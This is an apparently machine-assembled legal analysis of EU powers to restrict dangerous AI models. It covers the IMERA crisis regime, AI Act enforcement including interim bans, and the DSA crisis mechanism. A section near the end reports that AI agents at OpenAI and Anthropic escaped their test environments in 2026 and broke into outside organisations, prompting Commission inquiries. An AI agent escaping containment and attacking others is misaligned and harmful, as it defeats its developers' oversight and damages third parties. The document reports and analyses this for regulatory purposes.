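Whenever the Council uses Article 122(1), it has to show that the treaty covers the measure, and it may spend years defending that claim in court. The IMERA largely avoids this problem because Parliament and the Council, which adopted it together in October 2024, settled in advance which events count as a crisis, who declares one and what the Commission may then do. An AI restriction under the IMERA would therefore be easier to defend than one under Article 122(1), but the IMERA does not allow any, and in some crises it could stop member states from imposing restrictions of their own.

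### The border closures behind the law

In the early days of COVID-19, member states put up barriers to trade and travel without coordinating them. The Luxembourg government's *Exposé des motifs*, which explains the country's draft rules for applying the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA, 2024), recalls that unilateral border closures worsened shortages of essential products such as face masks. The IMERA's recitals add that the closures were especially hard on industries that rely on mobile workers, including cross-border commuters. The Commission lost several weeks, partly because it was unclear which national authority it should contact. Companies complained that they could not find out which restrictions applied where.

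The drafters therefore set out to keep borders open and to help member states find scarce goods. This aim limits what the IMERA can do about AI, because officials who suspend a model stop a service from crossing borders, which is the kind of obstacle the law exists to prevent.

### Which AI emergencies would count

Article 3 defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden, natural or man-made event of extraordinary nature and scale". The event can happen inside or outside the EU, but it must disrupt free movement or supply chains and have, or be capable of having, a severe negative impact on the internal market.

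Recital 7 suggests that an AI-enabled attack that paralysed freight companies across Europe could count as "unexpected", even though experts have been warning about AI-enabled attacks for years. It gives forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyber attacks as examples of crises, and treats such events as "reasonably unexpected" because they are so exceptional. An earthquake can qualify even though there will certainly be more earthquakes, because nobody knows when or where the next one will happen.

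The word "sudden" is a greater obstacle because it probably excludes slow problems, such as European companies' growing dependence on a few AI providers. The requirement of disruption excludes other problems, such as a laboratory finding that a model can write working attack code, because the finding itself does not delay goods or close borders.

The IMERA also does not apply to financial services, including payments, or to electricity and other energy products. This is a serious gap for AI, because the Council's economic argument under Article 122(1) would be strongest for attacks on banks and power companies. Under the IMERA, the Council could not list payments or electricity as crisis-relevant. It could respond only to the effects on other goods and services, for example if food deliveries stopped because hauliers could not pay for fuel.

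### How the Council activates the two modes

The vigilance mode is for threats, and the emergency mode is for crises that have already begun. The procedure is nearly the same for both:

1. National liaison offices report significant incidents to the Commission and to each other.
2. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board advises the Commission on whether the situation meets the conditions. Each member state has one representative on the Board, and the Commission chairs it.
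3. The Commission takes the Board's opinion into consideration and, if it thinks that the conditions hold, proposes that the Council activate the mode.
4. The Council decides by implementing act, for six months at most. When it activates the emergency mode, it can also adopt a list of crisis-relevant goods and services.
5. The Council can extend the mode by up to six months at a time, again on a Commission proposal. The IMERA does not limit the number of extensions.
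6. When the Commission considers an emergency over, it must propose without delay that the Council end the emergency mode.

The Council can activate the emergency mode without first activating the vigilance mode. It has no deadline, so the timing depends on how quickly the Commission proposes activation and ministers agree. Parliament does not vote on activation, but it has an observer on the Board, it can question the Commission, and the other institutions must inform it of the Council's acts as soon as possible. It also helped write the conditions for activation, which it cannot do when the Council acts under Article 122.

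The vigilance mode requires a threat that could become an emergency within the next six months. Under Article 14, the Commission and the Council must consider how soon that might happen, how many companies it would affect and how important they are, how it would affect critical goods and services, and which areas it would affect. National authorities then monitor the supply chains of the goods and services that the Council has listed. They can ask companies for information, but the companies do not have to answer.

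The IMERA lets the institutions act on a threat before it has done any damage, while Article 122(1) leaves open whether they can. If tests showed that a model could disable the software that ports run on, and its developer was about to publish the weights, the Commission could propose the vigilance mode at once. But the EU would gain little from it. Member states could find out who supplies security services to ports and ask the Commission to buy some on their behalf, but nobody could use the IMERA to delay the release.

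Activating the emergency mode requires "concrete and reliable evidence". Under Article 17, the Commission and the Council assess whether the crisis creates an obstacle to free movement that affects at least one vital sector. If the crisis disrupts supply chains, they must also consider whether there are substitutes for the missing goods, services or workers. The article lists nine indicators for the assessment, including the number of incidents that member states have reported, the number of users who depend on the disrupted sector, whether companies have failed to solve the problem voluntarily within a reasonable time, and whether the EU has activated another crisis mechanism, such as the medical supplies framework.

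A supply chain disruption can justify activating the emergency mode only if member states have responded with divergent national measures or are likely to. Suppose that five member states blocked a popular AI model after an attack and the other 22 did not. The blocks would be obstacles to the free movement of services, so they could help to justify activating the emergency mode. But the Commission and the courts would then examine whether the five states had gone too far, whereas supporters of a Union-wide restriction would want the other 22 to follow them.

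### The second stage and information requests

Even after the emergency mode is activated, the Commission can use its three main powers over companies and products only for goods and services on the Council's list, and only after adopting an implementing act that identifies which of them are concerned. According to the recitals, it should adopt such an act only if companies have not found a voluntary solution within a reasonable time. A committee of national representatives votes on these acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can put information requests and emergency product procedures into effect before the vote, but it must wait for the vote before making priority-rated requests.

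Article 27 lets the Commission request information from companies when there is a severe shortage of a crisis-relevant good or service, or an imminent threat of one. The information must be strictly necessary for judging whether other measures, such as joint purchasing, could relieve the shortage. The Commission must first ask companies to answer voluntarily. If that does not produce enough information, the Commission adopts an implementing act and then sends each company an individual decision giving it up to 20 working days to reply.

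The company must provide the information or explain why it cannot. It may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. The recitals mention other reasons for refusing, such as the risk of breaching a confidentiality agreement under the law of a non-EU country. The IMERA sets no fine for a company that gives an inadequate reason or ignores the decision.

The Commission may ask only about production capacity and stocks, expected output over the next three months, and disruptions or shortages in the supply chain. Under the article's wording, the questions about capacity, stocks and output apply only to goods. A company that sells access to a model over the internet supplies a service, so the Commission could ask it only about disruptions and shortages.

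A provider might still have to report that a data centre had failed, that it was turning customers away for lack of computing power, or that it depended on a single cloud company. If the Council had also listed servers, the Commission could ask manufacturers how many they had in stock and how many they expected to make. It could then roughly estimate how much computing power Europe could add in the coming months, which would help it advise member states on where to send the servers.

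The Commission would learn almost nothing about whether a model was dangerous. It could not ask for capability test results, details of a training run, or evidence that customers were using the model to attack others. It also could not ask whether someone had stolen the weights, because a theft leaves the provider's copy intact and so causes no shortage. The AI Act's information powers are much better suited to these questions.

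The Commission also may use the answers only for the purpose for which it requested them. It could not, for example, give a provider's report on its data centres to colleagues investigating the safety of the provider's model.

An AI company might try to use the IMERA's weak information power to avoid more demanding requests under the AI Act. Under recital 77, once the Council has activated the emergency mode, only the IMERA's rules apply if another EU law also lets the Commission request information for the same purpose. The company's argument should fail, because a request about a model's safety has a different purpose from a request about a shortage.

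### Priority-rated requests

Under Article 29, the Commission may ask a company established in the EU to prioritise producing or supplying a crisis-relevant good, but only if there is a severe and persistent shortage that the IMERA's other measures cannot relieve. The Commission must tell the company that it is free to refuse, and under the recitals the company need not give a reason. The official EUR-Lex summary also describes companies as free to refuse.

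A company that accepts a request is bound by it. The Commission adopts an implementing act that fixes the quantity, the deadline, the beneficiaries and a fair price. The price must take account of the other business the company gives up. The request then takes precedence over the company's existing contracts. If the company breaks its promise deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000, or up to €25,000 if it is a small or medium-sized enterprise.

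Suppose a cyber attack destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of hospitals, and a European manufacturer accepted a priority-rated request to supply them with servers before anyone else. An AI developer that had ordered the same servers would have to wait. It could not claim damages for the delay if the law of a member state governed its contract, though it might be able to under Californian law. This is the closest such a request comes to limiting AI, and it depends on the manufacturer's consent.

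The power does not extend to services, so the Commission could not use it to ask a cloud company to run hospitals' software ahead of an AI training run, even if the company were willing.

### Faster approval of products

The emergency product procedures in Article 28 help manufacturers sell crisis-relevant goods sooner. They apply to goods covered by 16 existing EU laws on products such as machinery, radio equipment and protective clothing. The bodies that check whether products meet EU rules must deal with crisis-relevant goods first. If the checks take too long, a national authority can allow a product onto its own market before they are complete, provided the product meets the safety requirements. The Commission can then extend that permission to the whole EU. Manufacturers may also rely on certain national and international standards instead of the European ones.

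The 16 laws do not include the AI Act, so the Commission could not use Article 28 to bring an AI model to market faster. Nor could it use Article 28 to take one off the market. Two companion acts, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) and Directive (EU) 2024/2749, amend the 16 laws. Both also deal with market surveillance (the authorities' checks on products already on sale), but only under the laws they amend, so they do not change the authorities' powers under the AI Act.

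### What the legislature removed

The Commission's original proposal would have given it considerably more power. The articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459* (2022) differ from the final law on these points:

| Subject | 2022 proposal | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the vigilance mode | The Commission decides | The Council decides on a Commission proposal |
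| Listing crisis-relevant goods and services | The Commission decides | The Council decides on a Commission proposal |
| Strategic reserves | The Commission can set targets for each state and, in exceptional cases, order a state to meet them | No such power |
| National restrictions on goods and services | States notify drafts and normally wait 10 days; the Commission can order them to drop or abolish a measure | No such procedure; states report only certain restrictions on the movement of persons |
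| National bans on types of services | Forbidden unless inherent to the nature of the crisis | No such rule |
| Information requests | Companies must answer; fines of up to €200,000 | Companies answer or explain; no fines |
| Priority for crisis-relevant goods | Companies accept or explain why not; fines of up to €200,000 for failing to explain | Companies can refuse without explanation |
| Breaking a promise to give priority | Up to 1% of average daily turnover for each working day, capped at 1% of annual turnover | Up to €100,000 in total |

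For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the proposed fine for a broken promise would have been about €274,000 per working day, up to €100 million in total. Under the final law, the most it would pay is less than half of one day's fine under the proposal. Large technology companies would hardly notice this, so concern for their reputation and their relations with governments is more likely to make them keep their promises.

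*How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes the rules on priority orders as the most problematic part of the proposal, because they would have let the Commission instruct companies without their consent. This slightly overstates the power the Commission had asked for, because a company could have declined by showing, for instance, that it lacked the capacity or that the order would cause it particular hardship. But it would have had to give its reasons within 10 days, and the Commission could have published them, so the pressure to accept would have been strong.

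The cuts are some evidence of how governments and Parliament might react to a proposal for emergency powers over AI. Even just after a pandemic, they did not want the Commission to be able to fine a company for withholding information about its stocks. They might be more willing to accept compulsory measures against a model that was causing visible harm. But they would probably still resist letting the Commission suspend models on its own authority, and might again insist that the Council decide.

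The most important deletion for AI may be the rule on national bans. Under the proposal, a member state that banned, say, all AI agents in response to an emergency would have had to show that the ban was inherent to the nature of the crisis. The Commission could also have ordered the state to lift the ban. Without these rules, the final law leaves member states more room to restrict AI than the Commission had wanted.

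### No power to withdraw or suspend a product

The IMERA places only two binding duties on companies in an emergency. They must answer an information request or explain why they cannot, and they must carry out a priority-rated request they have accepted. Member states must keep barriers down, monitor supply chains and coordinate their purchases. The Commission can recommend that member states share scarce goods, expand production or speed up permits. Neither the Commission nor the Council can order a company to stop selling a product, recall it or switch it off.

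The Council could not fill this gap by adding measures when it activated one of the modes. Article 14 requires its implementing act to set out "the vigilance measures to be taken", but monitoring is the only vigilance measure in that part of the law, and an implementing act that went beyond the law could be annulled.

One could argue that removing a dangerous model protects the supplies it threatens. This argument has some force under Article 122(1), but it fails under the IMERA because the Commission may ensure the availability of goods and services only through the measures listed in the act, and a ban is not one of them.

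The IMERA does offer two ways to obtain restraint from AI companies by agreement. Under Article 10, the Board can recommend that the Commission start work on voluntary crisis protocols, in which companies decide beforehand what each will do in an emergency. For instance, AI providers could agree to block requests for attack code from new accounts as soon as the Council activated the emergency mode. They would have to settle what kind of disruption the protocol covered and exactly when it would begin and end. Nobody could force a provider to join, and the provider with the weakest safeguards might well stay out. But a protocol would save time in a crisis, when lawyers might otherwise spend days discussing what a provider was prepared to do.

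The other way is through public contracts. In either mode, two or more member states can ask the Commission to buy critical or crisis-relevant goods and services for them. If it bought AI services to help hospitals and ports defend themselves, it could require the provider to run extra security tests or limit who had access. In the emergency mode, the agreement between the Commission and the participating states can prevent them from buying the same services elsewhere, unless they need more and the Commission agrees. A large joint order would give the Commission some bargaining power, though a provider that did not want the contract could ignore the conditions.

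### How the IMERA could protect AI services

The IMERA is better suited to a shortage of AI in Europe than to a dangerous AI model. Suppose a foreign provider suddenly cut off its European customers, and several governments reserved the data centres on their territory for their own hospitals and ministries. This would disrupt services across borders, and national responses would diverge. The Council could activate the emergency mode and list AI services as crisis-relevant if it could show they were essential for responding to the crisis.

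It might do the same after a major cyber attack, because defenders use AI models to find and repair weaknesses in software. Attackers may be using the same models. Governments might then disagree about whether to keep a model running or switch it off.

Article 21 would restrict the neighbour's choices. While the emergency mode is active, member states may not respond to the emergency with any of several kinds of measure. Four of them matter for AI:

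- **Measures without a time limit.** A government could not ban a model indefinitely in response to the emergency, whether or not the Council had listed AI services.
- **Export bans within the EU.** If a listed AI service ran in a Belgian data centre, Belgium could not stop it from serving hospitals in France.
- **Limits on cross-border services that cause shortages.** Belgium could not block a service supplied from Ireland if the block disrupted the supply chains of crisis-relevant goods or services, or made them scarce.
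- **Discrimination.** Belgium could not treat a provider worse because its registered office was in another member state.

The rule on shortages would probably cause the most argument. Belgium could say that blocking one model did not create a shortage because its hospitals could use others. The provider could reply that the hospitals had built their defences around its model and could not replace it during an attack. The rule might even protect an AI service that the Council had not listed. If the Council had listed protective equipment, and its makers planned their deliveries with an unlisted model, blocking that model could disrupt a crisis-relevant supply chain.

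Normally, a government that restricts free movement can defend the restriction as a proportionate way to protect public security or public health. According to recital 43, the measures that Article 21 forbids are "manifestly disproportionate", and courts should assess them under the IMERA rather than the treaty. Belgium would therefore lose its usual defence, although the IMERA does not affect member states' responsibility for national security.

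The outcome is less clear if a Belgian authority suspends an AI system under the AI Act. The authority could argue that Article 21 does not apply because it is enforcing ordinary safety rules, not responding to the emergency. That would be convincing if it had opened its investigation months before the attack. If it acted the day after the attack and gave the attack as its reason, the provider could argue that Article 21 took precedence. The IMERA does not mention the AI Act, so a court would have to decide which law prevailed.

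The Council could avoid much of this trouble by writing a narrow list. If it listed only the AI services that hospitals and network defenders use, member states would have more freedom to block access for everyone else. If a listed model turned out to be the source of the danger, the Council could also amend the list during the emergency, on a proposal from the Commission.

Article 21 binds only the member states, so it would not prevent the Council from suspending a model under Article 122(1). The Council would look inconsistent, however, if it had just declared the same model essential. The IMERA can therefore reduce member states' power over AI in a crisis without giving the EU any power to impose restrictions itself.

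The legislature removed the Commission's proposed power to order states to lift their restrictions, so the Commission would have to enforce Article 21 through ordinary infringement proceedings, which often take years. A provider could act faster by going to a national court. EU regulations apply directly in the member states, so the provider could rely on Article 21 in that court and ask the judge to suspend the block while the case was pending.

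### Semiconductors and the Chips Act

An authority could not use the IMERA to slow down AI development by controlling the supply of chips, because Article 2 excludes semiconductors. The exclusion seems to cover chips more clearly than the products and services that use them. The Council could probably still list servers or cloud computing as crisis-relevant, since a server is much more than a chip, but a manufacturer might dispute this.

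Parliament and the Council had already created a separate crisis regime for semiconductors in the Chips Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, after a chip shortage forced European car factories to stop production. Under the text adopted in 2023, the Council can activate a "crisis stage" on a proposal from the Commission. It can do so only if a serious disruption of supply or trade causes a shortage that keeps critical sectors, such as health care or energy, from getting essential products.

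The Chips Act lets the Commission demand more of companies than the IMERA does. In the crisis stage, the Commission can require chip companies to provide information and fine them if they do not. It can also oblige certain factories to prioritise orders for critical sectors. These are mainly factories that have applied for a special status under the Act, which brings advantages such as faster permits. The Commission can also buy chips on behalf of member states.

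None of this is a power to restrict AI. If a factory had to make chips for medical devices first, an AI company might wait longer for its order. But most of the advanced chips used to train AI models come from Taiwan, where the Commission cannot direct factories. The Chips Act also does not cover chips already running in data centres. And the Council could not activate the crisis stage if chips were plentiful and only their use was dangerous.

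Offering companies an advantage in return for emergency duties would be more useful for AI than the powers themselves. The EU could, for example, give AI developers access to publicly funded supercomputers on condition that they agreed to pause a training run or suspend a model if the Council declared an emergency. The legislature would probably accept this more readily than a general power of compulsion, because every company would have agreed to the duty beforehand. However, it would not cover developers that have enough computing power of their own, and those developers are likely to have the most capable models.

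### The first months

The Council appears not to have activated either mode by early December 2026, just over six months after the IMERA began to apply. The Act's definitions are therefore untested, and no court has had to decide what counts as a crisis or a shortage.

On 15 July 2026 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 24 member states because they had not reported full transposition of the companion directive on emergency product procedures, according to Eunews' *EU launches infringement proceedings against Italy and 23 other countries* (2026). The list in the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* omits only Estonia, Spain and Slovakia. The IMERA does not depend on this directive, but until governments change their national laws, manufacturers of products such as radio equipment may not be able to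 use the faster procedures in every member state.

The Luxembourg government planned to give its economy ministry all three national roles under the IMERA: representing the country on the Board, exchanging information with other governments, and answering questions from citizens and companies. This should make it clear whom to contact. It would not provide much expertise in AI, so the ministry would have to find specialists elsewhere in an AI emergency. The IMERA allows for this by letting each state send an additional representative to the Board who knows the sector concerned.

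The article in the *Common Market Law Review* gives the law a cautiously favourable assessment. It finds that the IMERA seems "fit for purpose" and is at least meant to address all the problems the internal market had during the pandemic. Its assessment is less certain for other kinds of crisis, and it raises the question of whether common rules will make crises easier to manage or constrain the institutions.

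In an AI emergency, the IMERA's common rules would help if governments were competing for scarce computing power, as they did for masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The EU institutions would need another law to switch off a model quickly, because the IMERA does not allow it.

Parliament and the Council could change that by adding a power to suspend dangerous services under Article 114. The Commission must evaluate the IMERA by 29 November 2029 and within four months of the end of any vigilance or emergency mode. It must also propose amendments where appropriate. Unless the Commission acts sooner on its own initiative, lawmakers may not seriously discuss such a power until a crisis has shown the need for it.

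## What the EU can already order under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Under the AI Act, the EU can already get an AI model taken off the market without first declaring a crisis. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against companies that develop general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. If these ordinary powers were enough, the Council would find it much harder to justify using Article 122. The powers are considerable, but they depend on a company having broken the Act's rules or on tests showing a serious risk, and some have legal weaknesses that a company could exploit in court.

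### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Neither the Council nor Parliament votes on individual cases. Every provider must document its models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission says it can also designate other models because of their capabilities, their number of users or the tools they can access. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence and biological incidents among the risks.

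The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and keeps its formal powers for cases that these talks don't resolve.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, but the Act does not specify the deadline's length, so it could be very short in an emergency. The Commission can also ask for safety test results, which it cannot do under the IMERA. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web, points out that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is punishable in itself.

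If the documents do not settle the question, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has raised an alert. It must first consult the board on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights and to the computers that run the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers tried. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without the delay of a call for applications.

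Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. The EU spent months seeking Anthropic's agreement over its Mythos model and did not get it until June, according to The Next Web.

Article 93 contains the power closest to an AI restriction. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models;
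- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The point about reducing risks requires an evaluation, but the point about withdrawal does not. Read literally, the text could let the Commission ask for a withdrawal without having tested the model. A provider would object that the harshest measure cannot have the loosest conditions, and a court would probably ask why a milder measure would not have worked. But the text does allow the Commission to act on other evidence, such as an attack already under way, when there is no time for a full evaluation.

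A withdrawal "request" under Article 93 can fairly be counted as a binding order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the fine is the only sanction. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and a company that earned more than this from the model might decide to keep selling it for a while. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for calculating the amount, but the sentence that grants the power refers only to fines, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could charge a provider for each day of delay. Before fining a provider, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court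 of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Parliament and the Council gave the Commission these powers in June 2024. Four months later they adopted the IMERA, which reserves the main crisis decisions for the Council. They seem to have been more comfortable letting the Commission enforce detailed rules against a company than letting it decide when there is a crisis.

### Interim measures

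The Commission's fastest power is in the implementing regulation it wrote, not in the AI Act itself. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act.

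The 21-day period for replies does not apply at this stage, and the regulation sets no maximum duration. In theory, the Commission could therefore stop the supply of a model within days, without a vote by ministers.

A provider would have a serious legal objection to an interim ban, because an implementing act must stay within the law it applies. The AI Act authorises the Commission to lay down arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but it does not mention interim bans on models. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission such a power over large online platforms in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, so the provider could argue that they deliberately left it out of the AI Act.

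The Commission could rely on *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The regulation then in force did not mention interim measures either, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late. A withdrawal under Article 93 might also come too late. The analogy is imperfect, since in competition cases the Commission could order a company to end an infringement, while under Article 93 it can only make a request and punish refusal. *Camera Care* would probably support a short suspension while the Commission prepared an Article 93 request, but would less easily support an open-ended ban.

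Article 101 also leaves a gap in enforcement, since it does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. A careful Commission would send an Article 93 request along with the interim measure, so that it could fine a provider that ignored both.

Even if the power is valid, it applies only to a provider that appears to have broken the rules. This may not be much of an obstacle with the most capable models, because their providers must mitigate systemic risks, and a model about to cause great harm suggests that its provider has not. But the provider could show that it had followed accepted practice and that nobody had foreseen the danger. If the Council acted under Article 122(1), it would not have to prove an infringement.

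### National authorities and the Union safeguard procedure

For AI systems, enforcement starts in the member states. Article 79 and Article 81 set out how a ban in one country can spread to the others:

1. A national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days.
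3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their countries too.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the state and the company, and decides within six months of the notification. If it approves the ban, all member states must restrict the system. If it does not, the first state must lift its ban.

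The periods are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as the sexual image generators added by the Omnibus. The maximum times, starting when the authority demands a correction, are roughly as follows:

| Type of infringement | No objection | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Any other infringement | 3 months and 3 weeks | 6 months and 3 weeks |

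A single country can act much faster than this, because its authority may set a deadline of a day or two and then impose a ban immediately. Other states could open their own cases without waiting. A duty on all member states to follow takes months, and an objection from one state is enough to delay it.

The procedure is also meant only for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or power supply. A general assistant that helps people write software is usually not high-risk. Under Article 80, an authority can overrule a provider that has classified its system as not high-risk, but only if the classification was wrong.

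The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has temporarily weakened the procedure further. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. An authority must find that a system breaks the Act before it can use Article 79, and until those dates high-risk systems have few requirements to break.

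The Omnibus changed who supervises many AI systems, but did not amend Articles 79 to 81 or the Commission's powers over models. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category includes assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. There are exceptions. For example, national authorities still supervise safety components in critical infrastructure, such as a system that helps to control a power grid.

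The AI Office must notify the national authorities before it bans or withdraws a system it supervises, but it does not need to wait for their objections, and they cannot veto its decision. Before it formally finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send preliminary findings. Recital 33 of the Omnibus suggests that it can also order corrective action under the general powers of product safety authorities, which might be quicker.

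The Omnibus also expressly allows the AI Office to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, this is about €1.4 million a day. After 220 days, the total would exceed the maximum single fine for ignoring an Article 93 request. The Commission might therefore do better to proceed against a popular assistant as an AI system than against the model it runs on, although other companies could still use the model through an API.

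National authorities have lost some freedom in return. An authority worried about one of these systems must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

### Where the AI Act's powers run out

The clearest gap is for models whose weights have been released, because Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act apply only to providers. The Commission could not use these articles to make other people delete their copies of a model, or to order a cloud company to stop running it for customers. A company that substantially modifies a model may become a provider, but the Commission would have to find every such company and deal with it separately.

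Even if Pistillo is right that the Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it, several of the measures in Article 93 are poorly suited to such a model. Restricting a model's supply, withdrawing it and recalling it all concern a model that has reached other people. The Commission would do better to request that the company reduce a systemic risk, which could include keeping the model off the internet or giving fewer automated agents access to it. But the Commission needs an evaluation before it can make that request, and it would have to know that the model existed.

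The AI Act gives the Commission the least power over training and testing, because Article 2(8) excludes work done before release. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 to pause a training run merely because it expected the finished model to be dangerous. The scope of this exclusion has become the main legal question in the Commission's first big enforcement case.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

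In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began.

The first reported use of the new powers came in early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

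It became known in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. One of the subjects Virkkunen mentioned was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It is unclear whether the two companies were among the September recipients, and other reports date their requests to October.

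Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected EU-based organisations.

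Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but says the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

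Scannell has the stronger argument here. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and both involve supplying it or using it for its intended purpose. A break-in is neither, however much damage it does in Europe. Article 2(8) also leaves "testing in real world conditions" outside the exclusion, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The break-in was unplanned, so it does not meet that definition, even though the agent was on the open internet.

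The Commission has a more promising argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is consistent with this argument. The companies can reply that the duty applies only to models that reach the market. The Commission's case would be strongest if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in the EU or went on sale soon afterwards. If a model left the company only by escaping, Scannell's reading would be hard to overcome.

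The companies might also object that the incidents happened before 2 August 2026. This is a weaker defence, because the duties had already applied for almost a year when the incidents happened, and only the Commission's powers to enforce them began on that date.

More than four months passed between the first talks and the reports of planned investigations. The break-ins were already over by then, so the delay does not show how fast the Commission could act in an emergency. But if an agent were still active, the Commission would face the same dispute about its powers on the first day, and a company could use the same arguments to resist an interim order.

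### The crisis mechanism of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets rules for online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Parliament and the Council added a crisis mechanism, Article 36, during the final negotiations in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised fears about wartime disinformation.

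A crisis exists under Article 36 when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Examples in the recitals include armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. The definition does not require an economic situation or trade disruption, so an AI-assisted attempt to spread a deadly pathogen would fit much more easily here than under Article 122(1).

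The Commission decides, but only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national authorities responsible for the DSA. The Council and Parliament have no vote, although the Commission must report to both afterwards. The Commission can require a company to do three things:

- assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to;
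- find and apply effective and proportionate measures to prevent or limit that contribution;
- report to the Commission on what it has done.

These duties can last up to three months. If the crisis continues, the Commission can extend them by up to three more, again on the Board's recommendation.

An order under Article 36 binds the company to a result, but the company chooses how to achieve it. It might employ more moderators, change how it ranks content or switch off an AI feature. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective, it can order the company to reconsider them, but it still cannot dictate which ones to use. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 36 to order the suspension of a model, though a company that did nothing would risk a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

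The mechanism also applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers AI built into these services, such as the Grok chatbot on the social network X and the AI-written summaries in Google Search.

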